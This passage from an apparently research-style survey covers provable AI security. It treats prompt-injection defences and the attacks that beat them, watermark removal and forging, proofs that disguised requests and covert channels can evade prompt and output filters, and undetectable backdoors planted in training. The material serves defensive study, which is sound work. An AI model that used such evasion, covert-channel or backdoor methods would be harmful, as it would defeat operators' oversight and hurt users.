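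Full separation would rule out many ordinary tasks, so LLMbda has an "endorse" instruction that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A program might use it after a model has sorted an email into one of eight categories, in which case the attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second theorem shows that endorsing data in this way never weakens the protection of secrets. It weakens the protection against unwanted actions, but reviewers can see where in the program this happens.

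Randori, an LLMbda agent, completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 when nobody attacked it, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Endorsement accounted for part of this. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without.

Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it appears, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never have used. Writing the plan before reading untrusted text was enough to stop nearly all of those attacks. The evidence is also limited because the attacks came from AgentDojo's fixed list.

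### What remains outside the proofs

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks this attack, but it also blocks the legitimate payment. Labels record where text came from, so they can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one that arrives in the same file.

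Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, but Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker may trick the user into pasting hostile text. They also note that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A developer may also label a calendar as trusted even though strangers can often write to it by sending invitations.

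Some harm requires no tool call. An injection can make an agent give its user a false summary, and neither CaMeL nor Progent is designed to prevent this. An attacker can also cause harm through actions the agent is permitted to take. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, an injection may steer the agent towards the attacker's product, and Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop that.

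Relative security covers only leaks. Deleting Alice's files reveals no secret, so an agent that obeys an injected instruction to delete them can still be relatively secure. FIDES and Progent are more useful here because their rules apply to actions whether or not those actions reveal anything. Protection against both leaks and harmful actions requires both kinds of guarantee.

Attackers can also learn secrets from side channels, such as timing or error messages. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An injection makes the agent try the tool, and an attacker who can see the refusal learns the setting. The number of messages can also carry information, but the event-level definition does not cover this leak because it compares only runs that send the attacker the same number of messages between reads.

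Finally, the rules themselves may be bad. Villa and colleagues point out that people make mistakes when writing Progent policies by hand, and that hostile text can lead a model to loosen them. The solver catches any loosening, but people who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. PlanTERS has a similar weakness because it uses the plan as the standard for what the agent may reveal. If the planning model misinterprets Alice's request and writes a plan that emails her medical records to a stranger, the reference agent sends them, so the real agent counts as secure when it does the same.

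## Can a watermark be proved hard to remove?

Developers cannot control a text once a user has copied it, but they can make their model's writing recognisable by giving it a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector finds with a secret key. An attacker, such as a student handing in a chatbot's essay, wants to remove the pattern and keep the text. Cryptographers have proved that some watermarks survive limited editing and that, under plausible assumptions, none survives unlimited editing.

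### Hiding a pattern in random choices

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random. Some watermarks change the probabilities. KGW, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, slightly raises the probabilities of a "green" part of the vocabulary that changes from token to token, and the detector counts green tokens. This bias alters what the model writes, so users may be able to notice it.

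Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, leave the probabilities alone and replace the random numbers that decide each choice. Suppose the model writes in bits and gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. The watermarked model computes a number u between 0 and 1, which looks random but depends on the key, and writes 1 if u ≤ p. It still writes 1 with probability p. The detector recomputes u and gives the bit a score:

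- ln(1/u) if the bit is 1
- ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

Text written without the key scores an average of 1 per bit. Watermarked text scores higher because the model writes 1 when u is small. If 0 and 1 are always equally likely, the average is 1.69, so 1,000 watermarked bits score about 1,693, while 1,000 bits of unrelated text score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. A bit that the model was certain to write doesn't raise the average, so nobody can watermark a fully predictable answer, such as the answer to "2 + 2".

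If every response used the same sequence of numbers, users would notice that the model kept favouring the same openings. The model therefore starts each response with ordinary random choices. Once the opening is almost certainly unique, the model combines it with the key to compute the remaining numbers. The detector tries every possible length for the opening.

Christ and colleagues define undetectability with a security game:

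1. The challenger picks a secret key and flips a coin.
2. The adversary sends any prompts it likes to two systems. One is the original model. The other is a second copy of the original if the coin shows 0, and the watermarked model if it shows 1.
3. The adversary guesses the coin.

The watermark is undetectable if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage over guessing when trying to tell watermarked text from ordinary text. This also protects quality, because any efficient test that showed watermarked text to be worse could be used to detect the watermark. The proof needs only the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The scheme is also sound, meaning that it almost never flags a text written without the key.

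An undetectable watermark cannot leave a noticeable mark on any single token, because an adversary could find the mark by requesting that token many times. Christ and colleagues prove that users who can specify how a response begins can therefore produce a text with no detectable watermark by assembling it from one-token responses. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token text would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

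### Codes that look random

Editing the text is an easier way to defeat this scheme, because detection needs a long stretch of unchanged words. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), Christ and Gunn designed a watermark that tolerates scattered changes. An error-correcting code gives strings of bits, called codewords, a structure that a receiver can recognise even after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, nobody without the key can distinguish the codewords from random bits. The model uses a new codeword as its source of randomness for each response, so the bits of the text tend to match those of the codeword.

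The hidden structure consists of parity checks. Each check is a small secret set of positions, say the 4th, 17th and 52nd, where an undamaged codeword has an even number of 1s. The detector counts how many checks a text passes. Unrelated text passes about half of them. If each bit of a watermarked text is wrong with probability e, a check on t positions passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ

In one example, each word of a 2,000-word text stands for one bit, and there are 1,000 checks on three positions each. Before any editing, 10 percent of the bits disagree with the codeword. An attacker without the key then replaces some of the words at random, and each new word has the right bit half the time.

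| Words replaced | Wrong bits | Checks passed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 756 |
| 20% | 18% | 631 |
| 40% | 26% | 555 |
| 60% | 34% | 516 |
| All | 50% | 500 |

Unrelated text passes 500 checks, give or take 16, and has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 600. A detector with a threshold of 600 catches the text with 20 percent of its words replaced but misses the one with 40 percent. With ten times as many words and checks, the text with 40 percent replaced could be caught too, because it passes about 5,553 checks while unrelated text passes 5,000, give or take 50. But if the attacker replaces every word, the watermark can't be detected in a text of any length.

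Christ and Gunn prove that for any rate of random bit changes below one half, some undetectable watermark survives, provided that the model made enough random choices in writing the text and the changes do not depend on the key. If the text also has few repeated words, the watermark survives random deletions at any constant rate below 100 percent. It can still be detected in an excerpt that contains enough randomness. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) extends the guarantee to attackers who choose their edits, as long as they insert, replace or delete no more than a fixed fraction of the text.

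Christ and Gunn's proof rests on one of two hardness assumptions. Both involve learning parity with noise, the problem of distinguishing random bits from the answers to a system of yes-or-no equations with a fraction of the answers flipped. The first is that this problem is hard even for adversaries with far more than polynomial time. The second requires hardness only against polynomial-time adversaries, but adds that nobody can efficiently detect a single sparse parity check hidden in otherwise random data.

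The first version of the paper had two mistakes. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published result disproved its assumption about hidden parity checks at the chosen settings. Christ and Gunn had also overlooked that, in a long text, the errors in one part could depend on the key through earlier parts. They fixed both mistakes without weakening their main results.

### Codewords of realistic length

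The theorem describes what happens as codewords grow, but a chatbot's answers are short. In the 2,000-word example, an attacker with many watermarked texts could test all 1.3 billion sets of three positions and find the secret checks. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) points out that the most robust version of a published image watermark is vulnerable to this kind of search. If each check used ten positions, the attacker would have more than 10²⁶ sets to test. But after an attacker replaced 20 percent of the words, the text would pass only 50.6 percent of such checks. The detector would need roughly 270,000 independent checks to distinguish that from the 50 percent expected by chance, so the text would have to be longer than 270,000 words.

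Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tested the security of Christ and Gunn's construction. At some settings, they could detect the watermark with about four million (2²²) operations. They estimate that 128-bit security against their removal attack would need codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits, about 17 million, and they put the longest model outputs at 2¹⁵ tokens. When they tried the text watermark on a DeepSeek model, readable text contained so little randomness that the intended detector could not find the mark. Images have more room for a watermark, and they think practical versions for images may be possible.

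The 2025 paper on permuted puzzles also proposes new codes, but their security depends on a conjecture that few people have had time to attack.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

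- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a text responds to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good response to any other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally good essays on a topic, and the key marks ten of them. The attacker starts from a marked essay and makes random changes, keeping only those that do not lower its quality. After enough changes, the result hardly depends on the starting essay. The changes do not depend on the key either, because the attacker doesn't know it. The detector therefore flags the final essay only 1 percent of the time, as it would any other good essay written without the key. The developer could mark more essays, but then the detector would also flag more essays that people wrote themselves.

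If the detector's false-positive rate is ε, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2. The factor of one half appears because the assumptions in this version of the theorem cover only responses of roughly median quality or better. If the assumptions also cover weaker responses, the probability approaches 1 − ε. The argument requires no hardness assumption and applies to every watermark, including ones the attacker knows nothing about.

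The assumption about quality is plausible because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The assumption about small changes fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but nobody can watermark that answer either. The theorem's main weakness is that it sets no practical limit on the number of changes needed. Zhang and colleagues removed the watermarks of three text schemes, and GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) disputes how well the attack works. In its experiments, texts still showed traces of their origin after hundreds of changes, and automated quality judges often made mistakes. The attack removed watermarks 26 percent of the time, or 10 percent when people checked the quality of the results.

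This theorem is consistent with Christ and Gunn's. Their watermark survives as long as the attacker leaves a fixed share of the text unchanged, as in the upper rows of the table. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker continue until nothing useful remains of the original choices, as in the last row. They acknowledge that a watermark may resist an attacker who must stay close to the original. But a student has no reason to stay close, since a different essay that earns the same grade is just as useful.

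An attacker with access to the detector can submit edited versions, see the verdicts, and use them to make changes that depend on the key. Christ and Gunn's theorem does not cover such changes. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) addresses such attacks on image watermarks when the attacker queries the detector in batches.

### Forged watermarks

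Someone may also want to add a watermark, for example to make it look as if a company's model wrote a threat. Robustness makes this easier, because a text with a few altered words keeps its watermark even if the changes reverse its meaning. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) reconciles robustness with preventing forgery by fixing a rule for when two texts count as close. The detector must accept a text that contains a long enough passage close to something the model wrote, and nobody should be able to produce an accepted text without such a passage. Under this definition a lightly altered text does not count as a forgery, so whoever chooses the rule has to decide how much alteration is acceptable.

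*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a watermark can be robust, unforgeable and checkable by anyone if certain components exist. One is a function that produces a summary of the content that barely changes under permitted edits. Adversarial examples again make it hard to build such a function that withstands deliberate attack.

Watermarks already in use do not have such proofs. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack in which a second model learns from watermarked text and then produces text with the same mark. The attack worked against KGW and Google's SynthID.

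### Watermarks in use

Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to mark generated content. The accompanying code of practice requires robustness, according to the law firm Freshfields. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID in which the key and a few preceding words determine each random choice, so an edit also disturbs the choices just after it. If each choice depended on the four preceding words, replacing 20 percent of the words at random would leave about a third of the choices checkable, and replacing half would leave 3 percent. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but a complete rewrite will.

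Tests of SynthID have found different removal rates. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most successful attack, also a paraphrase, worked on only 14 percent of samples. The two studies used different criteria for success. The detector in the forensic study had also recognised only 20 percent of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing, so many of the marks it did find may have been barely detectable. That study used the version of SynthID in MarkLLM, a research toolkit, not Google's own deployment. *VOW* (2026) tested its own scheme against paraphrasing by newer models and concludes that its detector is suited to relatively intact text.

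False alarms are a more serious problem than missed watermarks when people use a detector to accuse someone. The forensic study measured a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent for SynthID. At that rate, a teacher who checked 200 honest essays would wrongly flag about 11. Undetectable watermarks have a soundness proof that rules out such a rate if the key is long enough.

The programmer Sean Goedecke argues that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove (*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, 2026). The impossibility theorem largely supports this for a determined attacker. A watermark can still catch the many people who paste a chatbot's answer without changing it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend weak watermarks for keeping AI-generated text out of training data, where usually nobody is trying to hide its origin. A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected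 one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude if someone has paraphrased or translated it, or if the passage is too short.

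## What have cryptographers proved that filters and inspections cannot do?

The theorem that no watermark survives unlimited rewriting applies to every watermark, including designs not yet invented. Cryptographers have proved similar limits for filters, which check what goes into a model or comes out of it, and for inspections that look for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. These theorems rule out methods that would work for every model, but a company can't use them to work out how often its own filter fails.

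### Filters on prompts

The company's filter reads every message before the chatbot does, so the company has a reason to keep it small and fast. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference in computing power. Take any language model, any limited set of short harmful requests, and any source of ordinary prompts with enough variety. Then there is an altered version of the model, and an efficient way to disguise each request, such that:

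- The altered model almost always treats ordinary prompts exactly as the original does.
- It responds to a disguised request almost as the original would respond to the plain one.
- No filter with much less computing time than the model has more than a small advantage in telling disguised requests from ordinary prompts.

For example, if that advantage is at most 0.01, a filter that blocks 90 percent of the disguised requests must also block at least 89 percent of the ordinary prompts.

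The hardness assumption concerns time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996. Solving one takes a long chain of multiplications, each of which needs the previous result, so extra processors help little. Whoever makes the puzzle knows a shortcut. In the theorem, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. If the model can perform t steps in a row, the theorem covers filters limited to well under t^ε steps, where ε is a constant below 1 that the theorem does not specify. If t were a trillion and ε were 0.9, t^ε would be about 60 billion steps.

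Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold even when the filter is more powerful than the model, provided the attacker has a key that matches one in the model. The table includes their theorem about output filters, which does not require such a key.

| What the filter reads | Key | Filters that fail | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Those with much less time than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
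| Prompts | The model publishes a key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption |
| Prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Outputs | None | Even some that run for exponential time | Time-lock puzzles |

A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues use watermarks to show the limits of this defence. If some undetectable watermark survives a certain kind of edit, then an attacker who shares a key with the model can write prompts that survive it too. A filter that makes only such edits must reject these prompts or let them work. Known watermarks survive limited editing, so light rewriting is a poor defence against this attacker. The theorem does not cover a filter that rewrites a prompt from scratch, keeping only its meaning.

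### Some models or all models?

The altered model checks every prompt for a hidden request and carries out any it finds. An honest developer has no reason to build such a model. The theorem shows that every original model has an altered version like this, and that this single version defeats every filter in the class. It doesn't imply that any deployed chatbot behaves this way.

Ordinary chatbots have a milder form of the problem, because a small filter may be unable to decode some prompts that the model it protects can. But a prompt in an obscure code looks unusual, and a strict filter can block anything it can't decode. This defense fails in the theorem because the disguised prompts look ordinary.

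The disguise also requires many free choices in how the prompt is written, and a ten-word question offers few. The filter's possible advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographer's sense, because it shrinks only polynomially as the security parameter (which plays the role of key length) grows. The theorem therefore gives no failure rate for the company's filter, and the best evidence about that rate still comes from adaptive tests such as those by Nasr and colleagues.

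Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. The first conclusion is right if it means that no filter can be trusted in front of an arbitrary model, but the theorem doesn't prove that filters fail for every model.

The filter should have computing time comparable to the model's, at least for risky topics, because the version of the theorem without keys then no longer applies. The versions with keys matter when someone may have tampered with the model, so the company needs to know who trained it. The company can also monitor the model's internal activity, since the model has to recover a disguised request before acting on it. The theorem does not cover such monitors, but nobody has proved that they would recognise the request.

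### Filters on outputs

A filter on outputs reads the model's answer, and possibly the prompt, before the user sees anything. The theorem about these filters changes the standard of harm as well as the model. It starts with any model whose answers vary enough and any standard that scores how harmful an answer is. There is then an altered model and an altered standard such that:

- The altered model can produce answers that are about as harmful under the new standard as the original's answers to harmful requests were under the old one.
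- The two standards almost always agree about the original model's ordinary answers.
- No filter can tell the altered model's harmful answers from ordinary ones, even if its running time grows exponentially with the security parameter, up to a certain rate.

The gap in computing power is now between what the filter has and what it would need to compute the standard of harm. Ball and colleagues treat the standard as a fact about the world that neither the model nor the filter can look up. They need this gap because a program that could quickly compute the standard would be a perfect filter.

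Villa and colleagues object that the attacker can change both the model and the definition of harm. Their AIOracle game fixes the rule φ for acceptable results before play begins. A system that hides messages forbidden by φ would fail their completeness condition, which requires good results when nobody interferes with training. They describe the altered model and standard as communicating through a covert channel that the filter cannot detect.

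The objection limits what the theorem implies for a system with a fixed rule, but it doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem's phrase "there is a standard of harm" does not mean that an attacker chooses the standard. The theorem rules out a general method for building an output filter for any given standard. The altered standard is not absurd, because a harmless-looking essay that contains instructions for making a poison is harmful if the reader can extract them.

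In the main version, extraction could take exponential time, so no reader could do it either. Ball and colleagues note that easier puzzles also work, but only against faster filters. This case is more worrying in practice because a filter may have one second to decide, while a reader can spend a week, about 600,000 times as long.

The result is also compatible with Villa and colleagues' theorem about combining a generator with a checker. The theorem assumes a checker that is complete and secure for its rule, and Ball and colleagues prove that some rules have no efficient checker. Villa and colleagues accept that a checker may have to be about as complex as the generator.

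Designers should therefore prefer rules that a program can compute. For example, nothing the model hides in the text affects the email assistant's rule about addresses. Designers can also reduce the room for hidden messages by restricting a model to yes-or-no answers, as FIDES can.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm plants a backdoor that guarantees approval when an application is changed slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and sells these changes to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because the changes that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance.

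In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether more careful inspection would reveal a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The strength of their results depends on what the inspector is allowed to see.

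Anyone who trains a classifier, whatever its design, can plant a backdoor that an inspector cannot detect just by running the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build digital signatures. The backdoor's trigger is in effect a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, even someone who reads the model's code cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. They might still notice that the code checks signatures, because the construction does not hide this.

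In the stronger theorem, the inspector can see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The theorem covers one kind of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw. Its fake random numbers contain a pattern that works as the trigger. Finding the pattern would mean solving a version of learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about arbitrary lattices. A similar theorem for another one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few variables.

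The trigger can be small. For an input with d values, its size is about d^ε, where the attacker can choose any ε above zero. Ignoring constant factors, if d is 10,000 and ε is 1/4, the trigger's size is about 10, compared with about 100 for the adversarial examples that arise naturally in theory.

This backdoor uses the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. The signature-based backdoor resists this kind of copying, but nobody had combined that resistance with protection against an inspector who sees everything.

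Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the stronger theorem does not apply. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture in April, still describes such backdoors as possible only for a limited class of models. The quantum algorithm of November 2026 does not undermine the lattice assumption, since it exploits structure that arbitrary lattices lack. If someone found a fast algorithm for arbitrary lattices, this backdoor might become detectable.

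### What an inspection can still establish

These theorems also limit robustness certificates. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that gave every input an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the backdoored classifier from the robust one. Nobody could then certify even a robust classifier by examining it.

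Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee is about the vote among noisy copies of the input, and it holds even if an attacker built the classifier. But it doesn't guarantee that the vote is right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who wants one particular input misread can corrupt the classifier's answers all around it, which makes the vote stable but wrong. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can also choose a trigger larger than the guarantee covers.

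If a bank fine-tunes the firm's model, the backdoor might survive. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same answers but that standard gradient-based training cannot change. The converted network has one more layer and is similar in size.

The bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the firm trained the model honestly. Because the stronger backdoor is planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, the proof must cover these too, or the bank must supply them. Producing such proofs takes far more computation than the training, and Alam and Saalmann note that efficiency is still an obstacle for large models. A model trained honestly on poisoned data would also pass the check.

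A bank should therefore not treat a clean inspection as evidence that a model from an untrusted firm has no backdoor. The bank can instead control the training or use a defence that works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Their method relies on a known structure in the correct answers. They compare it to washing hands without checking for germs first, an analogy from the cryptographer Or Zamir.

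Suppose the right answer f(x) is a fixed multiple of x, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The firm's model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, which the firm chose. To get the answer for x, the defender picks a random number u, asks the model about x + u and about u, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

Each question on its own is completely random, so the firm cannot make it land on a corrupted input. The chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2 percent. If the defender repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below one in 30 million, even if x itself is a trigger.

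Alam and Saalmann describe the version for polynomials. If the right answer is a polynomial of degree k, the defender draws a random line through the input, queries the model at k + 1 other points on the line, and works out the value at the input from those answers. This succeeds at least two-thirds of the time if the model is wrong on no more than a fraction 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs, and repetition improves the odds. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients, so relearning it from scratch would take far more data than the four answers the defender needs per attempt.

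Real-valued data is harder, because x + u may lie outside the range on which anyone tested the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by carefully choosing random points on a line, but the repair magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n variables, the model must be accurate to within δ/20n on almost all inputs to keep the error after the repair to at most δ. If n is 100 and the bank can tolerate an error of $1,000, the model must usually be accurate to within 50 cents. The attacker may still control the answer within that $1,000 margin.

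They also produce complete clean models for another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees. Any accurate model of such a function must contain the same few dominant patterns. The defender extracts these patterns from the suspicious model, then uses trusted data to estimate how much each one matters. The resulting clean model is almost independent of which accurate model the attacker supplied.

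All these methods require the model to be accurate on average and the correct answers to have the assumed structure. The bank can test the model's accuracy but may not be able to test for the structure. The theorems also assume that inputs follow a known distribution. Loan decisions may be close to linear, but nobody has found a comparable structure in language. Alam and Saalmann list as open questions whether natural language has such a structure "in any meaningful way" and what structure a defender needs in general.

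This gives designers a reason to separate out tasks with a simple known structure, such as calculating a price from a formula, because a provable repair is possible for those parts even if it isn't for the rest.

### Which classes of function can a defender protect?

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function from an agreed class and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger. The changed function must stay within the class and may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of all other inputs. The defender sees the function and an input, and has to reject the trigger while accepting almost all ordinary inputs. A class is defendable if some strategy for the defender succeeds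 with high probability.

If computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The defender can win if ε is well below one divided by this number. A class can be too rich to defend. For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the class contains every way of answering "yes" or "no" to them. The attacker starts with random answers and flips the one for the trigger. The full set of answers is still completely random, so the defender cannot tell which one changed.

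A defender with realistic computing time can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Suppose the algorithm needs 1,000 examples and the attacker has changed the model's answer on one input in a million. The defender runs the suspicious model on 1,000 random inputs and trains a new model on the answers. The chance that any of these answers was changed is at most 0.1 percent, so the new model has almost certainly learned the original function. The two models will usually disagree on the trigger, and the defender then rejects that input.

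Decision trees of limited size are easier to defend than to learn, at least when inputs are random strings of bits. An attacker who may change the tree's output on only a tiny fraction of inputs has to put the trigger at an endpoint that few inputs reach, because changing a common endpoint would affect too many inputs. The defender can therefore reject every input that reaches a rare endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, rejecting inputs at endpoints that each receive less than one input in 100,000 rules out fewer than 1 percent of all inputs.

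If secure indistinguishability obfuscation and standard cryptography exist, no efficient defence works for the whole class of general programs of moderate size. An attacker can scramble the program so that the change is impossible to locate. This result is more relevant to large neural networks than the result about trees, because such networks can represent very general programs. But it doesn't rule out a defence for a narrower class, and training might produce networks with a structure that a defender can use.

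Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their setting reverses some of these roles. The attacker chooses the input under attack, while nature chooses the distribution and the correct answers. A designer relying on either result has to decide which threat model fits. A threat model with a random trigger, for example, fits poorly when a customer can buy a chosen change to a loan application.

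### Giving a good answer without recognising an attack

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defenses when the trainer is honest and the attacker chooses inputs after seeing the trained model. A detector must flag any input that the model gets wrong, while a mitigator may either flag the input or give a correct answer of its own. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs.

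For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector can be used as a mitigator by returning the model's answer whenever it raises no flag. To build a detector from a mitigator, the defender flags any input on which the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct answer, so if they disagree and the mitigator is right, the model must be wrong.

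This comparison fails for a chatbot because two good essays on the same topic will differ. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that the difference matters by constructing a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. If training uses K examples, the mitigator needs only about √K fresh ones, up to a constant factor, or roughly a thousand for a million training examples. No detector works, even if it uses far more examples than training did and the attacker has only a handful of examples.

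The proof uses an artificial task in which every question has a level of difficulty, and a correct answer is itself a question at a higher level. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until the questions are too hard for the model. Encryption hides the level of half of all questions, so a detector can't identify which of those are too hard. The mitigator doesn't need the level, because it can use its fresh examples to compute an answer from a higher level while everything stays encrypted. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including a way to compute on encrypted data. Nobody has shown that answering ordinary prompts has the same property as this task.

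A 2026 revision of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, measures computing power instead of examples. It constructs a generative task for which every published model trained within a given compute budget can be attacked undetectably, even if the model comes with a fixed rule for flagging inputs. A defender who computes a new answer after seeing the input can succeed with about the square root of the training budget. If training took 10²⁴ steps, the defender would need about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

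This fits some experiments with reasoning models, which can spend more computation on a prompt before they answer. The revision cites Zaremba and colleagues, who found that extra computation improved resistance to many kinds of attack. But it also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that the benefit can reverse if the attacker sees the model's reasoning, and McDonald and colleagues, who found that extra computation helps mainly when training already covers the kind of input under attack. The theorem does not directly explain these results, because its defender performs a separate computation and does not reuse the trained model.

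A company that runs a chatbot could therefore spend part of its filtering budget on producing a safe answer to every prompt, for example by having a trusted system answer the most sensitive ones afresh. If the company runs a classifier, it can treat disagreement between two systems as a warning. The revision proves that every learnable classification task has either a general attack or a fixed defence once one side has a quadratic advantage in computing power. It leaves open whether the same is true of learnable generative tasks for any large enough advantage.

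## How does a proof support the claim that a deployed safeguard resists attack?

Suppose the company behind the email assistant uses a runtime monitor that accepts a request only if it carries the user's digital signature, and allows mail only to addresses in that request. The company has proved that, in a mathematical description of the system, an outsider who cannot forge signatures cannot make the assistant send mail to any other address, however badly the model behaves. It now wants to tell customers that the product resists such attacks. To support that claim, it needs an argument that what it proved about the description also holds for the product.

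Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and notes that six British industries use the method. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A case may argue that the AI system is incapable of the harm, that safeguards prevent it, that the system reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. A theorem about a safeguard supports the argument that safeguards prevent the harm. Developers must also justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights.

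*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case that contains no theorem. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer hires a red team, a group of people who attack the system, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each member needs. A second model converts these times into expected harm, on the reasoning that fewer novices persist when the safeguards slow them down more. The case also requires that the requests resemble those of real attackers, that the red team be more competent on average than a novice, and that the developer be able to correct a growing problem within about a month.

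For the email assistant, a theorem could replace the part of the argument that infers resistance from a red team's failures. Four premises would still separate the theorem from the claim:

| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stay within the restricted attack model | A broad model, years of failed attacks, an unclaimed bounty | A way to send mail without passing through the monitor |
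| The theorem's assumptions hold | Long study of the mathematical problem behind the signatures | A fast method for forging signatures |
| The code matches the model | Machine-checked proofs about the code, and tests of everything around it | A bug in the program that reads addresses |
| The policy forbids the right things | Review by people who know how attackers misuse mail, and records of past incidents | A leak through a web request, which the policy doesn't mention |

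In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes defeaters that contradict a claim, weaken its evidence, or break the link between the two. A working attack from outside the model would contradict the first premise. If the company cites an unclaimed bounty as evidence, that evidence would be weaker if few skilled people had heard of the bounty. If the company rewrote the monitor after the bounty ended, the evidence would be sound but would concern a different program.

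### Adding up the doubts

As an illustration, suppose the company's experts estimate that the four premises, in the order of the table, have probabilities of failing of 0.10, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The 0.01 would suit a mathematical problem that cryptographers have studied for decades, but not a new one.

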